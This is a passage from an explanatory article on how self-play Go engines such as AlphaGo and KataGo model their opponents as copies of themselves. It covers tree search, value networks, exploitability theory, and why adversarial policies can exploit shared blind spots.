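# How self-play game engines treat their opponents: the assumption that the other player is a copy of oneself

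## Go engines, self-play and what it means to model an opponent

Self-play game engines are computer programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves. The best known are the AlphaGo family, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, and the leading open-source Go engine is KataGo. When one of these programs looks ahead during a game, a single neural network guides the choice of moves for both sides, so the program plans roughly as though its opponent were a copy of itself. This is true during training but usually not in real games, where the opponent may be a weaker human with a head start or a program trained only to beat that engine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built a program to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

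### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones, so misjudging one large group can decide a game.

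A group that encloses two separate empty points, called "eyes", is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but can play only one stone per turn. A stone played in either eye would have no liberties and capture nothing, because the other eye would still be open. A surrounded group without two eyes has to make them, connect to a safe group, or capture some of the surrounding stones before its own liberties run out. If it can't, experienced players seldom play out the capture and instead agree that the group is dead.

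Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession. KataGo learned the game under area scoring, as described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points, where the half point prevents ties.

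Human players remove dead stones from the board before they count. Computer Go uses the Tromp-Taylor rules because they leave nothing for the players to agree on. These rules count every stone still on the board as alive, so a player who leaves a doomed enemy stone uncaptured can lose the territory around it. Wu relaxed this for KataGo's training games, where a player need not capture stones inside "pass-alive" territory, which an algorithm can prove safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes.

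Players of unequal strength can have a close game if the weaker one gets handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), equates two stones with a lead of about 17 points between top players.

### Policy, value and search

The neural network in such an engine does two jobs. As a policy network, it takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. On a 19×19 board, it outputs 362 numbers, one for each intersection and one for passing. As a value network, it estimates the chance of winning from the same position. The first AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks. Its successors use one network with two outputs, and the two names now refer to the parts that produce them.

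A player's chance of winning from a position depends on who plays the rest of the game. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that presented AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote v\*(s) for the result from position s if both players play perfectly, and vᵖ(s) for the expected result if one policy p chooses both players' moves. An engine's designers would like to have v\*, but nobody can compute it for Go, where a player has around 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts around 150 turns. So they trained the value network to estimate vᵖ as an approximation to v\*, using 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's policy network had played against itself. The win rate that this kind of network gives a position is therefore, strictly, an estimate of how often the player to move would win if the engine played both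 sides.

Tree search improves on these initial estimates by looking ahead. Later engines share the version from AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The search makes many passes, called visits, through a growing tree of possible continuations. Each visit starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each point a move that has scored well so far, or one that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program runs the network on it once and adds the resulting value to the running average of every move along the path. In match play, the engine uses up its allotted visits and then plays the move with the most visits. Because Black and White alternate, about half the moves chosen in each visit are the opponent's,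 and the same network guides those choices too.

Visits per move measure how much an engine searches. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, making 1,600 visits. More search makes an engine much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, Silver and colleagues rated the policy network without search at 3,055 and the complete program, with five seconds of search per move, at 5,185. According to the KataGo project's training site, a rule of thumb for its own engine is that doubling the speed, and with it the number of visits in a given time, may add around 150 to 250 Elo.

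### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero's training starts from a network with random weights, which plays random-looking Go, and repeats four steps.

1. The engine plays a game against itself. It runs a search in every position and draws its move at random, favouring moves with many visits. The same network guides both colours.
2. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and stores every position together with the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner.
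3. Training adjusts the network on these records, pulling the policy towards the search's probabilities and the value towards the actual winner.
4. The updated network goes back into the search, and new games begin.

Step 3 minimises l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². Here z is the result of the game for the player to move (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the value the network predicted, π is the search probabilities and p is the network's move probabilities. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. The loop makes progress because search usually finds better moves than the policy alone. Training the policy to imitate the search therefore strengthens the policy, which in turn strengthens the next round of search.

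Both training targets come from games the engine plays against itself. The target z is the winner of the game, and π is how the engine would move if it also chose the opponent's replies. The game records contain no information about how anyone else plays.

The two sides in self-play can differ somewhat. When Silver and colleagues improved the first AlphaGo's policy network by self-play, they matched it against randomly chosen earlier versions to keep it from overfitting to the current version. In KataGo's training games, one network plays both sides, but the amount of search changes from move to move. Wu gave a full search (600 visits at first, later 1,000) to a random quarter of the turns and a quick one of 100 to 200 visits to the rest, mainly to finish more games in the same computing time. In both cases the opponent still comes from the same line of networks.

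### From AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions played on the KGS Go Server, an online playing site, and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games, and after three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which also used no human games and applied one algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, training a separate network for each. Generating the self-play games took 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. KataGo, introduced in 2019 by David Wu at the trading firm Jane Street, also started from random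 play and used no outside games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. It needed less computation partly because Wu built in knowledge of Go. He hand-coded inputs such as how many liberties a group has, and used KataGo's own games to train the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point as well as the winner.

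Since November 2020, volunteers have continued KataGo's training on their own hardware. By 2026 they had contributed more than 95 million training games, and in April 2026 the KataGo site added a new strongest network. The project has also released networks built on the transformer, the design behind large language models. In *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports that these networks are significantly stronger at about the same speed.

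The Korean daily 서울신문, in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, and describes KataGo as widely considered the strongest Go AI. Shin received a two-stone handicap and had up to five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop computing while he thought. Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap, but they suggest that under those conditions two stones bring the best human to roughly even terms.

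### Four possible opponents

An opponent model is any part of a player that predicts how a particular opponent, or kind of opponent, will move. Human players use such models all the time, as when a teacher plans around a pupil's habit of answering every threat, whether or not it needs an answer. Wang and colleagues write that an agent in self-play models its opponent's moves with its own policy network, which is reasonable there because the policy really is playing itself. In that sense every self-play engine has a minimal opponent model, which covers only itself. It is harder to tell whether such an engine models opponents in any other way.

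To say that an engine "assumes" something about the other player means only that its evaluations would be right if that thing were true. The AlphaGo notation stretches to cover this. Write vᵖ𐞥(s) for the expected result from position s when the engine chooses its moves by policy p and the opponent by policy q. An engine that wants to know how good its position is has to put something in the place of q, and there are four candidates:

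- A perfect player. Here q is whichever policy is worst for the engine, and the engine looks for the p that does best against it.
- A copy of the engine, so that q = p. This is the same-player assumption: evaluating a position as if the opponent would choose moves just as the engine itself would.
- A copy with more or less thinking time. The opponent has the same network but a different number of visits, so it shares the engine's first impressions and reads further ahead, or less far.
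- A particular someone else. Here q comes from outside the engine, for instance from the games of human amateurs or from the network of a rival program.

The choice of opponent model can change which move an engine plays. Suppose an engine is slightly behind near the end of a game. It can play a quiet move, which loses by half a point unless the opponent slips in a simple endgame, or set a trap, which wins immediately unless the opponent finds one difficult reply. Against a perfect player both moves lose, so neither gives a better chance of winning. Now suppose (the numbers are invented) that the engine itself would find the difficult reply nine times in ten and would slip in the endgame one time in five. Against a copy of itself, the trap wins 10% of the time and the quiet move 20%, so the engine plays the quiet move. A copy with very few visits might miss the reply half the time, which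 makes the trap better unless that copy also slips in the endgame at least as often. Against a particular human, the better move depends on the person, since one amateur would always fall for the trap and another has recently studied that pattern.

In theory, assuming a perfect opponent and assuming a copy of the engine amount to the same thing. Silver and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on perfect play given enough simulations, so the copy would also play perfectly. Real engines stop after some hundreds or thousands of visits, and the two assumptions then differ in exactly the positions that the engine misjudges. A perfect opponent would punish the mistake, whereas a copy is likely to share it. Extra thinking time may not help the copy much if the error is in the network that guides its search.

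Which of these four opponents do self-play engines assume, and how do they play against the other three?

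## How the search chooses the opponent's moves

Self-play engines treat the opponent as a copy of themselves in two ways. During the tree search, the program chooses both players' moves by the same rule and with the same network, repeating the assumption at every move. The value network also contains the assumption because it learned what positions are worth from games the engine played against itself, and this does not change once training ends.

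### One visit, step by step

Say the engine is Black and has to move in position R. During one visit, it tries move a, which leads to position X with White to move, and then reply b, which leads to position Y, which is new to the tree.

Both moves come from a selection rule called PUCT. In AlphaGo Zero, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the program picks in each position s the move a with the highest total of

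Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where:

- Q(s,a) is the average result of the earlier visits that played a from s. It runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win) for the player to move at s.
- P(s,a) is the prior, meaning the probability that the policy network gives to a.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits that have played a from s so far, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total over all moves from s.
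- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used 5 and KataGo's published version 1.1.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others. Most choices therefore depend on the priors early in a search and on the averages later.

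When the search reaches Y, the program adds the position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves from Y, all of which start with zero visits. The value output v estimates the result for the player to move, in this case Black. If v is +0.4, Black's estimated chance of winning, w, is 70%, since v = 2w − 1.

In the last step, backup, the program carries v up the path and reverses its sign at each level, because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. White chose b, so b gets its first visit with a result of −0.4. Black chose a, so a gets +0.4. If a's average was 0.20 over nine visits, it is now 0.22 over ten. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues write the reversal as Q(s,a) = −V(f(s,a)), where f(s,a) is the position after the move and V is its value for the player who moves next.

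White's reply went through exactly the same procedure as Black's move, with the same constant, priors from the same policy network and averages built from the same value network. Wang and colleagues write the search in an equivalent form that makes this easy to see. They keep every value from the engine's point of view and have the program take the maximum of V + bonus on the engine's turns and the minimum of V − bonus on the opponent's. The same two estimates, policy and value, appear in both lines. (Their attack on KataGo changes the second line, taking the opponent's moves from KataGo's own network.)

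One network can rate moves for both sides because the program always presents the board from the point of view of the player to move. AlphaGo Zero's input has one set of grids for that player's stones and another for the other player's. When it is White's turn in the tree, the program puts White's stones in the first set, so the network rates White's moves just as it would if the engine were playing White.

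KataGo's search chooses the opponent's moves using the engine's own goals as well as its judgement. Wu added a small reward for the size of the win to the reward for winning, mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. The search reverses the sign of this reward for the opponent, so it picks moves that keep the loss small when the opponent is behind. A human who is ten points behind will often gamble instead, since losing by eight is no better than losing by twenty.

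The search does treat the two sides differently in how it explores unlikely moves. During training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors, at a weight of 25%, so that the search tries unlikely moves, but only at the root, the current position on the board. KataGo does this too, and also gives each root move it has tried at least once a minimum of √(2 · P · N) visits, where P is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits. Neither measure applies to replies further down the tree, so if the policy network gives a strong reply a very low prior, only the ordinary bonus can lead the search to try it.

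When the real opponent moves, AlphaGo Zero makes the resulting position the new root, keeps the part of the tree below it and discards the rest. The engine has much of its search already done if the opponent plays the expected reply, but starts almost from scratch after a reply it had barely explored. Either way, it still chooses the opponent's future moves with the same rule and network.

### What the value network learned to predict

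The values that the search averages have a copy of the engine built into them. AlphaGo's value network learned to estimate vᵖ, the expected result of "games played by using policy p for both players", as Silver and colleagues put it. Written out in full, the definition is

vᵖ(s) = E[ z_t | s_t = s, a_t…T ∼ p ].

Here z_t is the final result for the player to move at time t, E is the average over possible games, and the last part means that both players use the same policy, p, to choose every move from time t to the end of the game at time T.

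The training data closely followed the assumption that both players are the same. For each of the 30 million games, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. It played the first U − 1 moves with a policy network that imitated human experts, then played one random legal move. A second policy network, improved by self-play, finished the game for both sides. Only the position right after the random move went into the data, labelled with the game's result. The positions were therefore quite varied, including many that no good player would reach, but the same network always played them out.

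AlphaGo also evaluated each position with a rollout, a quick game played to the end in which a small, fast policy trained on human games chose both players' moves. The two players were again copies of each other, but much weaker ones. The policy matched the human move only 24% of the time, but it took just two millionths of a second per move. AlphaGo gave the value network and the rollout equal weight, but AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts.

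The priors in AlphaGo's search came from humans too. Silver and colleagues had a policy network improved by self-play that won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated experts, but AlphaGo played better with the imitating network's priors. Their explanation is that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training settles on the single best one. So AlphaGo's search selected the opponent's moves by starting with those a strong human amateur might play, then choosing among them using values learned from self-play.

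Its successors took both from self-play:

| Program | What the priors imitate, for both sides | Games that supply the value target |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015 version) | Moves by strong human players | Policy network against itself, without search |
| AlphaGo Zero | The engine's own search | Best network so far against itself, 1,600 visits per move |
| AlphaZero | The engine's own search | Latest network against itself, 800 visits per move |
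| KataGo (2019 paper) | The engine's own search | Current network against itself, 100 to 1,000 visits per move |

The version that beat Lee Sedol was an intermediate step, with a value network that learned from fast games the whole program, including search, had played against itself. The team repeated that procedure several times. The definition of vᵖ still holds for each later program, with p now standing for the network and search together. AlphaZero's one small change, as Silver and colleagues explain, was to predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws.

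The players in the games a value network learns from can be weaker than the engine that plays in a match. Most moves in KataGo's training games come from quick searches, so its value network learns mostly from the results of fast play. Wu accepted this because each game yields only one noisy result, so training needs many games, and because AlphaGo's value network had already learned well from games played without any search. When KataGo searches thousands of visits in a match, it therefore averages predictions about games between weaker versions of itself.

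Wu also trained KataGo on some positions that good play never produces. In 2.5% of positions, the training program tries an alternative move, usually drawn from the policy network's probabilities but occasionally chosen completely at random, and searches for the best reply. Early in 5% of games, it picks three to ten random moves, plays the one the network rates highest, and adjusts komi to make the game fair again. Wu wanted KataGo to be able to analyse amateur games, in which both players make mistakes that it would not. These measures broaden the range of positions, but KataGo's own search still chooses the reply to each strange move, and its own evaluation or play still determines the result.

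KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move, but Wu added that output only to improve training, and the search never uses it.

### Past versions as opponents

In one training stage, the first AlphaGo's policy network played earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues ran 10,000 batches of 128 games and drew the opponent for each batch from a pool that gained a new version every 500 batches, so it held about 20 by the end. They did this to stabilise training, since a policy that plays only its current self can overfit by learning tricks that work only on that opponent. In that kind of self-play, the opponent also changes whenever the policy does, so training could cycle without making progress.

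The pool had little direct influence on how AlphaGo played its matches. It shaped the policy improved by self-play, but the search did not use that policy for its priors. The policy affected the search only through the value network, which was trained on games the finished policy played against itself.

AlphaGo Zero had its best network so far play both colours, instead of drawing opponents from a pool. That network generated 25,000 games at a time, and a new network replaced it only by winning more than 55% of 400 test games against it. Training used the latest 500,000 games, so a network learned from the games of several predecessors, each playing itself. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with the latest network. KataGo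 brought back a lighter version of the test, which a candidate passes by winning at least 100 of 200 games against the current network.

This smooth progress is good evidence that the engine is getting stronger in general, and the results against other programs and human champions confirm it. It is weaker evidence of how the engine will do against unusual opponents, because a test match between a network and its immediate predecessor can't reveal a weakness that both have and neither exploits.

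### Averaging instead of minimax

The result of perfect play obeys a simple rule. At the end of the game, v\*(s) is the result. Everywhere else,

v\*(s) = maxₐ [ −v\*(f(s,a)) ],

so each player picks the move that leaves the other worst off. Game programmers call this minimax. Only the best reply counts: if White has thirty replies and one of them wins, Black's position is lost, however bad the other twenty-nine are.

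Traditional chess programs apply the rule directly. Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, looked ahead, scored the final positions with a handcrafted formula and worked backwards by minimax. It used a shortcut called alpha-beta to skip lines that couldn't affect the answer. This also makes a kind of same-player assumption, because the imaginary opponent picks the reply that the engine's own formula rates as best for the opponent, while a real opponent may know that the formula is wrong.

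AlphaZero instead values a position as the mean of all the evaluations below it in the search tree, including those reached through inferior replies. Silver and colleagues argue that this suits neural networks, whose evaluations can be badly wrong in odd positions. Minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, but averaging over many positions tends to cancel them.

Averaging is less sensitive than minimax to errors in the network's estimates. Suppose that White has 20 replies, each of which leaves Black with a true 50% chance of winning. The network's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of them are within 10 points of the truth. The average of the 20 estimates will be within a few points of 50%. Minimax picks the lowest, which will typically be around 31%, because one estimate out of 20 is likely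 to be far too low. AlphaZero, which searched 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, did not lose a game in a 100-game match between them. The match tested the whole program and not just the averaging, but it shows that an engine can play superbly without exact minimax.

Averaging would be a poor method if the search spread its visits evenly, because one winning reply would then disappear among the bad ones. PUCT prevents this by sending more and more visits to whichever reply is doing best for the player who chooses it. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues call the method a double approximation:

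Vₙ(s) ≈ v^Pₙ(s) ≈ v\*(s).

Here Pₙ is the way the search chooses moves for both sides after n visits. The average Vₙ approximates the result if both players chose moves that way, which in turn approximates the result of perfect play. Both approximations become exact as n approaches infinity.

Pₙ changes during the search. After a few visits, the imaginary opponent plays roughly as the policy network suggests, but after thousands it nearly always plays the reply the engine evaluates as best for it. The engine's win rate therefore starts close to a forecast against an opponent who plays without searching, and moves towards a worst case, as far as the network can recognise it.

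The move the search chooses for the opponent is never a forecast of what a particular person will do. In an informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's most-visited line included a reply for him, but he played a different move. In his commentary afterwards, he said he preferred AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Zero's priors were also slightly worse at predicting human moves than a network trained on human games, even though AlphaGo Zero was by far the stronger player. Silver and colleagues report that, in a collection of professional games, the top choice of AlphaGo Zero's networks matched the human move 49% of the time for the smaller network and 51% for the larger, compared with 54% for the network trained on human games.

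### An opponent with two replies

In this invented example, the engine is considering a move after which the opponent has only two sensible replies. The policy network gives reply A a prior of 0.95, and the engine's winning chance after it is 0.80. Reply B has a prior of 0.05, but it is a strong move that cuts the engine's winning chance to 0.10.

Suppose that the search has visited A 19 times and B once. This matches the priors, which is roughly how PUCT spreads its visits while the moves look equally good, as Wu notes. The average is

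(19 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.765.

The minimax value is 0.10, because a good opponent plays B. The estimate of 0.765 would be correct against an opponent who played A 19 times in 20, but it is far too high against anyone who has noticed B.

The next visit starts to correct it. From the opponent's side, A is worth −0.6 and B +0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, the bonus for A is 1.1 × 0.95 × √20 / 20 ≈ 0.23 and the bonus for B is 1.1 × 0.05 × √20 / 2 ≈ 0.12. The totals are −0.37 for A and 0.92 for B, so the search visits B. It goes on doing so for about 700 visits before A's growing bonus earns A another look. If each visit to a reply keeps returning the same winning chance, the average develops like this:

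| Visits so far | To A | To B | Average winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.765 |
| 40 | 19 | 21 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 19 | 81 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 19 | 381 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 977 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 9,926 | 0.105 |

The average never reaches 0.10, because it still includes the visits to A, but it rarely has to fall that far for the search to change direction. If another move offers a winning chance of 0.50, this move's average drops below that after 14 more visits, and the search begins to turn to the alternative.

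All of this happens only after the search first visits B, and a low prior can delay that visit for a long time. An untried move has no average, so the program has to assume one. KataGo's published rule takes the position's average and subtracts up to 0.2, with the subtraction growing as the search tries more of the likely moves. On the numbers above, the search would visit A 42 times before it tried B, and meanwhile it would estimate the engine's winning chance at 0.80. If a reply had a prior of one in a thousand, the search would make about 35,000 visits before trying it. AlphaGo Zero gives untried moves a value of 0, as in an even game. An even game is better for the opponent than a losing one, so with the same constant the search would try B on the second visit.

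### When the value network misjudges the reply

So far the search has only neglected B, and the value network rates the position correctly once the search reaches it. Now suppose the value network is also wrong and rates the position after B at 0.85 for the engine, when the true value is still 0.10. For instance, it might treat a large group as safe when the group can no longer be saved after B.

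The search now rates B slightly worse for the opponent than A, so B gets only the visits that its bonus produces. These are about 13 of the first 1,000, about 50 of the first 10,000 and only about 1,700 of the first ten million. By 10,000 visits, B's share has fallen to 0.5%, from the 5% that the prior alone would give it. The average stays at 0.80 throughout. More search reinforces the wrong answer, because PUCT is working correctly on false information.

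Those few visits can be enough to correct the mistake, because each one goes past B to a new position, and the network may evaluate some of those positions correctly. If the first 13 visits to B return 0.85 and the next returns 0.10, B's average drops to just under 0.80. The search then ranks B above A for the opponent and sends more visits there, which soon reveals how bad B is for the engine. Search normally corrects the network's mistakes this way, and this accounts for much of the strength it adds.

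The repair fails if the network makes the same mistake throughout the positions that the search reaches. Each visit adds one position to the tree, so 13 visits can reach at most 12 moves beyond B. If the group's death only becomes apparent after 20 moves, the search won't reach it. The search also has to find the opponent's follow-up moves, whose priors come from the same network that evaluates B as harmless. Averaging doesn't help either, because it cancels errors in different directions, and a network that wrongly counts a group as safe is likely to be too optimistic in every position where that group is still on the board.

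Low priors and bad values probably tend to occur together. If the policy network gives B a low prior, the engine rarely plays B in self-play, so the value network is trained on few games that show what happens next. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports errors of this kind in games small enough to check against the right answers. The researchers trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses until it played perfectly, and compared its value network's evaluations with the true result of every legal position. Some evaluations were completely wrong, such as a confident prediction of a loss where the player to move could win. The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. In some of these, the policy network picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

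Grupen and colleagues conclude that search hides such faults, since the program as a whole made no mistakes. This is easy in noughts and crosses, where a search can reach the end of the game within a few moves and replace the network's guess with the actual result, but in Go a search usually can't reach the end. Their experiments show that an engine can get perfect results even when its value network is badly wrong about positions the engine avoids. They don't show how common such errors are in an engine like KataGo, which has trained on tens of millions of games and deliberately includes some unlikely moves.

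## When assuming a copy is safe, and when it is not

A flaw in an engine's evaluations hurts its results only if an opponent can steer the game towards the flaw and exploit it. Game theory provides a guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a player could not improve its results against a copy of itself by any change to its play, no opponent can beat it on average. Self-play training aims to produce such a player, but real engines fall short. The guarantee also does not cover games in which the players share a goal or games with more than two players.

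### The minimax guarantee

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does in every possible position, with probabilities if the player randomises. We write u(p, q) for the average result of strategy p against strategy q, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Each pair of strategies plays two games, swapping colours after the first, to cancel the advantage of either colour. Then u(p, q) = −u(q, p), so every strategy averages exactly 0 against a copy of itself.

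The minimax value is the best result that a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it in the standard way, which in this notation is

v\* = max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q).

On the left, the player commits to a strategy p, and the opponent then picks the reply that gives p its lowest payoff. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal in a two-player zero-sum game, so a player with an optimal strategy could publish it in advance and lose nothing. If each player plays both colours, v\* is 0.

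Suppose that p is a best response to itself, so nobody facing p can do better than to play p too. A copy scores 0 against p, so u(q, p) ≤ 0 for any other strategy q. Because the game is zero-sum, u(p, q) = −u(q, p) ≥ 0. The player using p therefore at least breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who has studied p in full, without needing an opponent model. In Go with a half-point komi, one colour must have a forced win, so breaking even against everyone means always winning with that colour.

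The proof compares p with every possible strategy, so a player does not meet the condition just because it has looked for a way to beat itself and found none.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a player falls short of the guarantee:

e(p) = v\* − min_q u(p, q).

The q that produces the minimum is the best response to p. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each scores 0 on average against a copy. Against someone who always plays paper, rock loses, paper ties and scissors wins, for an average of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 per game. No opponent can make the player lose more than that on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

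| Player | Against a copy | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 0.5, paper 0.25, scissors 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

All three players score 0 against a copy, as any player must, because u(p, p) = −u(p, p) implies u(p, p) = 0. An engine's exploitability therefore can't be inferred from its results against itself. A match against an older version adds only one more opponent, but exploitability depends on the engine's result against whichever possible opponent does best against it. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) also argues that in any game where strategies can beat each other in a circle, results against a single type of opponent cannot establish how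 strong a strategy is.

Even a clear defeat can understate how much a player can be exploited. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train a player for Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. It lost 0.72 per game to a near-optimal player, but would have lost about 2.4 per game to an exact best response. By the second measure, it was slightly worse than a player who acts at random.

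Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the other's best response is an ordinary single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. But an exact answer requires going through the entire game tree. This is barely feasible for two-player, fixed-bet Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues put the figure for Go at about 10¹⁷⁰. For a Go engine, researchers can only train an opponent and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the engine's exploitability.

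Even an exact exploitability figure would not distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play from a program that always resigns, because both are as exploitable as a player can be. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training it takes to learn to exploit a player.

### What the convergence proofs cover

In two-player zero-sum games, an idealised form of self-play arrives at a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the other's past play, and these averages provably converge on minimax strategies.

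Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A learner that only answers its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but all have an exploitability of 1. In fictitious play, a learner that starts with rock and changes its move only when another is strictly better then plays paper three times, scissors six times and rock nine times. The runs keep getting longer, but each makes up a smaller share of the history so far, and the average approaches one third for each move. The average's exploitability is 0.3 after 10 rounds, 0.08 after 100, 0.026 after 1,000 and 0.008 after 10,000.

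Engines such as KataGo don't calculate a best response in each round, and in their training games a recent network plays itself, not the average of its whole history. The newest network also plays the matches, whereas the theorem is about the average of all the strategies so far. The theorem further assumes that the learner can find the best response among all strategies, while a network has to generalise from the tiny fraction of positions it has seen.

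A weaker result does apply. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that if players keep switching to their best response to each other and eventually stop changing, they have reached an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. But they may never stop, because a change by one player can change the other's best response. Training can also level off because the network has stopped finding improvements, which doesn't prove that none exist.

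### Why the estimate can be too optimistic

Let p now be a real, imperfect engine. Its value network estimates vᵖ(s), the expected result from position s against a copy. What the engine can count on is its result against the worst opponent, min_q vᵖ𐞥(s). A copy is one of the opponents included in that minimum, so

min_q vᵖ𐞥(s) ≤ vᵖ(s).

Even if the value network has learned vᵖ perfectly, its estimate is only an upper limit on what the engine can guarantee. The two are equal only in positions from which no opponent could do better than a copy.

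The gap can persist because the engine and its imagined opponent have the same blind spots. For example, a large group may look safe even though an opponent who knows a certain long sequence can capture it every time. Suppose the engine starts this sequence in only one self-play game out of 10,000 when attacking, and does nothing to prevent it when defending. The group then survives in 99.99% of self-play games. A value network that rates the group 99.99% safe is accurate on its training data, so training has almost no error to correct.

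In many ordinary positions the two copies' mistakes will roughly cancel, so vᵖ can be close to the result of perfect play. Against an informed opponent, only the engine makes these mistakes, so they don't cancel.

Wang and colleagues found that in games KataGo lost to their adversary, its value network typically gave it a winning chance of over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the decisive group. The estimates from the adversary's own network were less confident throughout and changed much more gradually.

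Shared blind spots can survive self-play, but this argument does not show that they are common. Self-play is good at removing weaknesses that either copy can find, because once the engine has discovered an attack, the same network learns both to carry it out and to defend against it. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, describe this as a continuous curriculum, since each player earns its reward by exploiting the other. Wang and colleagues likewise expected training to have already exposed the easy exploits. The weaknesses most likely to remain are those that only an improbable series of moves would reveal.

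### Weaker opponents and undervalued traps

Against a weaker player, the estimate is usually too low. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a tiny competitive game. The program chooses the branch that would give it 3 points if the opponent made the best reply, but the opponent replies badly and the program gets 7. For a perfect player, the minimax value is a guaranteed minimum, and the opponent's mistakes can only add to it.

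But a guaranteed minimum may be well below the best score available against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability is completely safe, because no opponent can beat it on average. It also averages only 0 against someone who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win every game.

Go engines lose winning chances in the same way when they undervalue traps, because they count only the chance that they would fall for the trap themselves. In the earlier endgame example, the engine chose a quiet move that wins 20% of the time against a copy over a trap that wins 10%. Suppose an amateur would fall for the trap 60% of the time and spoil the quiet endgame 30% of the time. The trap is now twice as likely to win, but the engine still plays the quiet move.

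An engine that assumes its opponent is a copy of itself will therefore miss some wins against weak opponents, but the assumption doesn't put it at risk if those opponents are weak in all areas of play. The assumption is risky against an opponent who plays badly overall but knows one of the engine's blind spots.

### Do strong players still form cycles?

Calling one player stronger than another assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale. Self-play training relies on this too, because it assumes that a version which beats its predecessor is also better than all earlier versions, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019).

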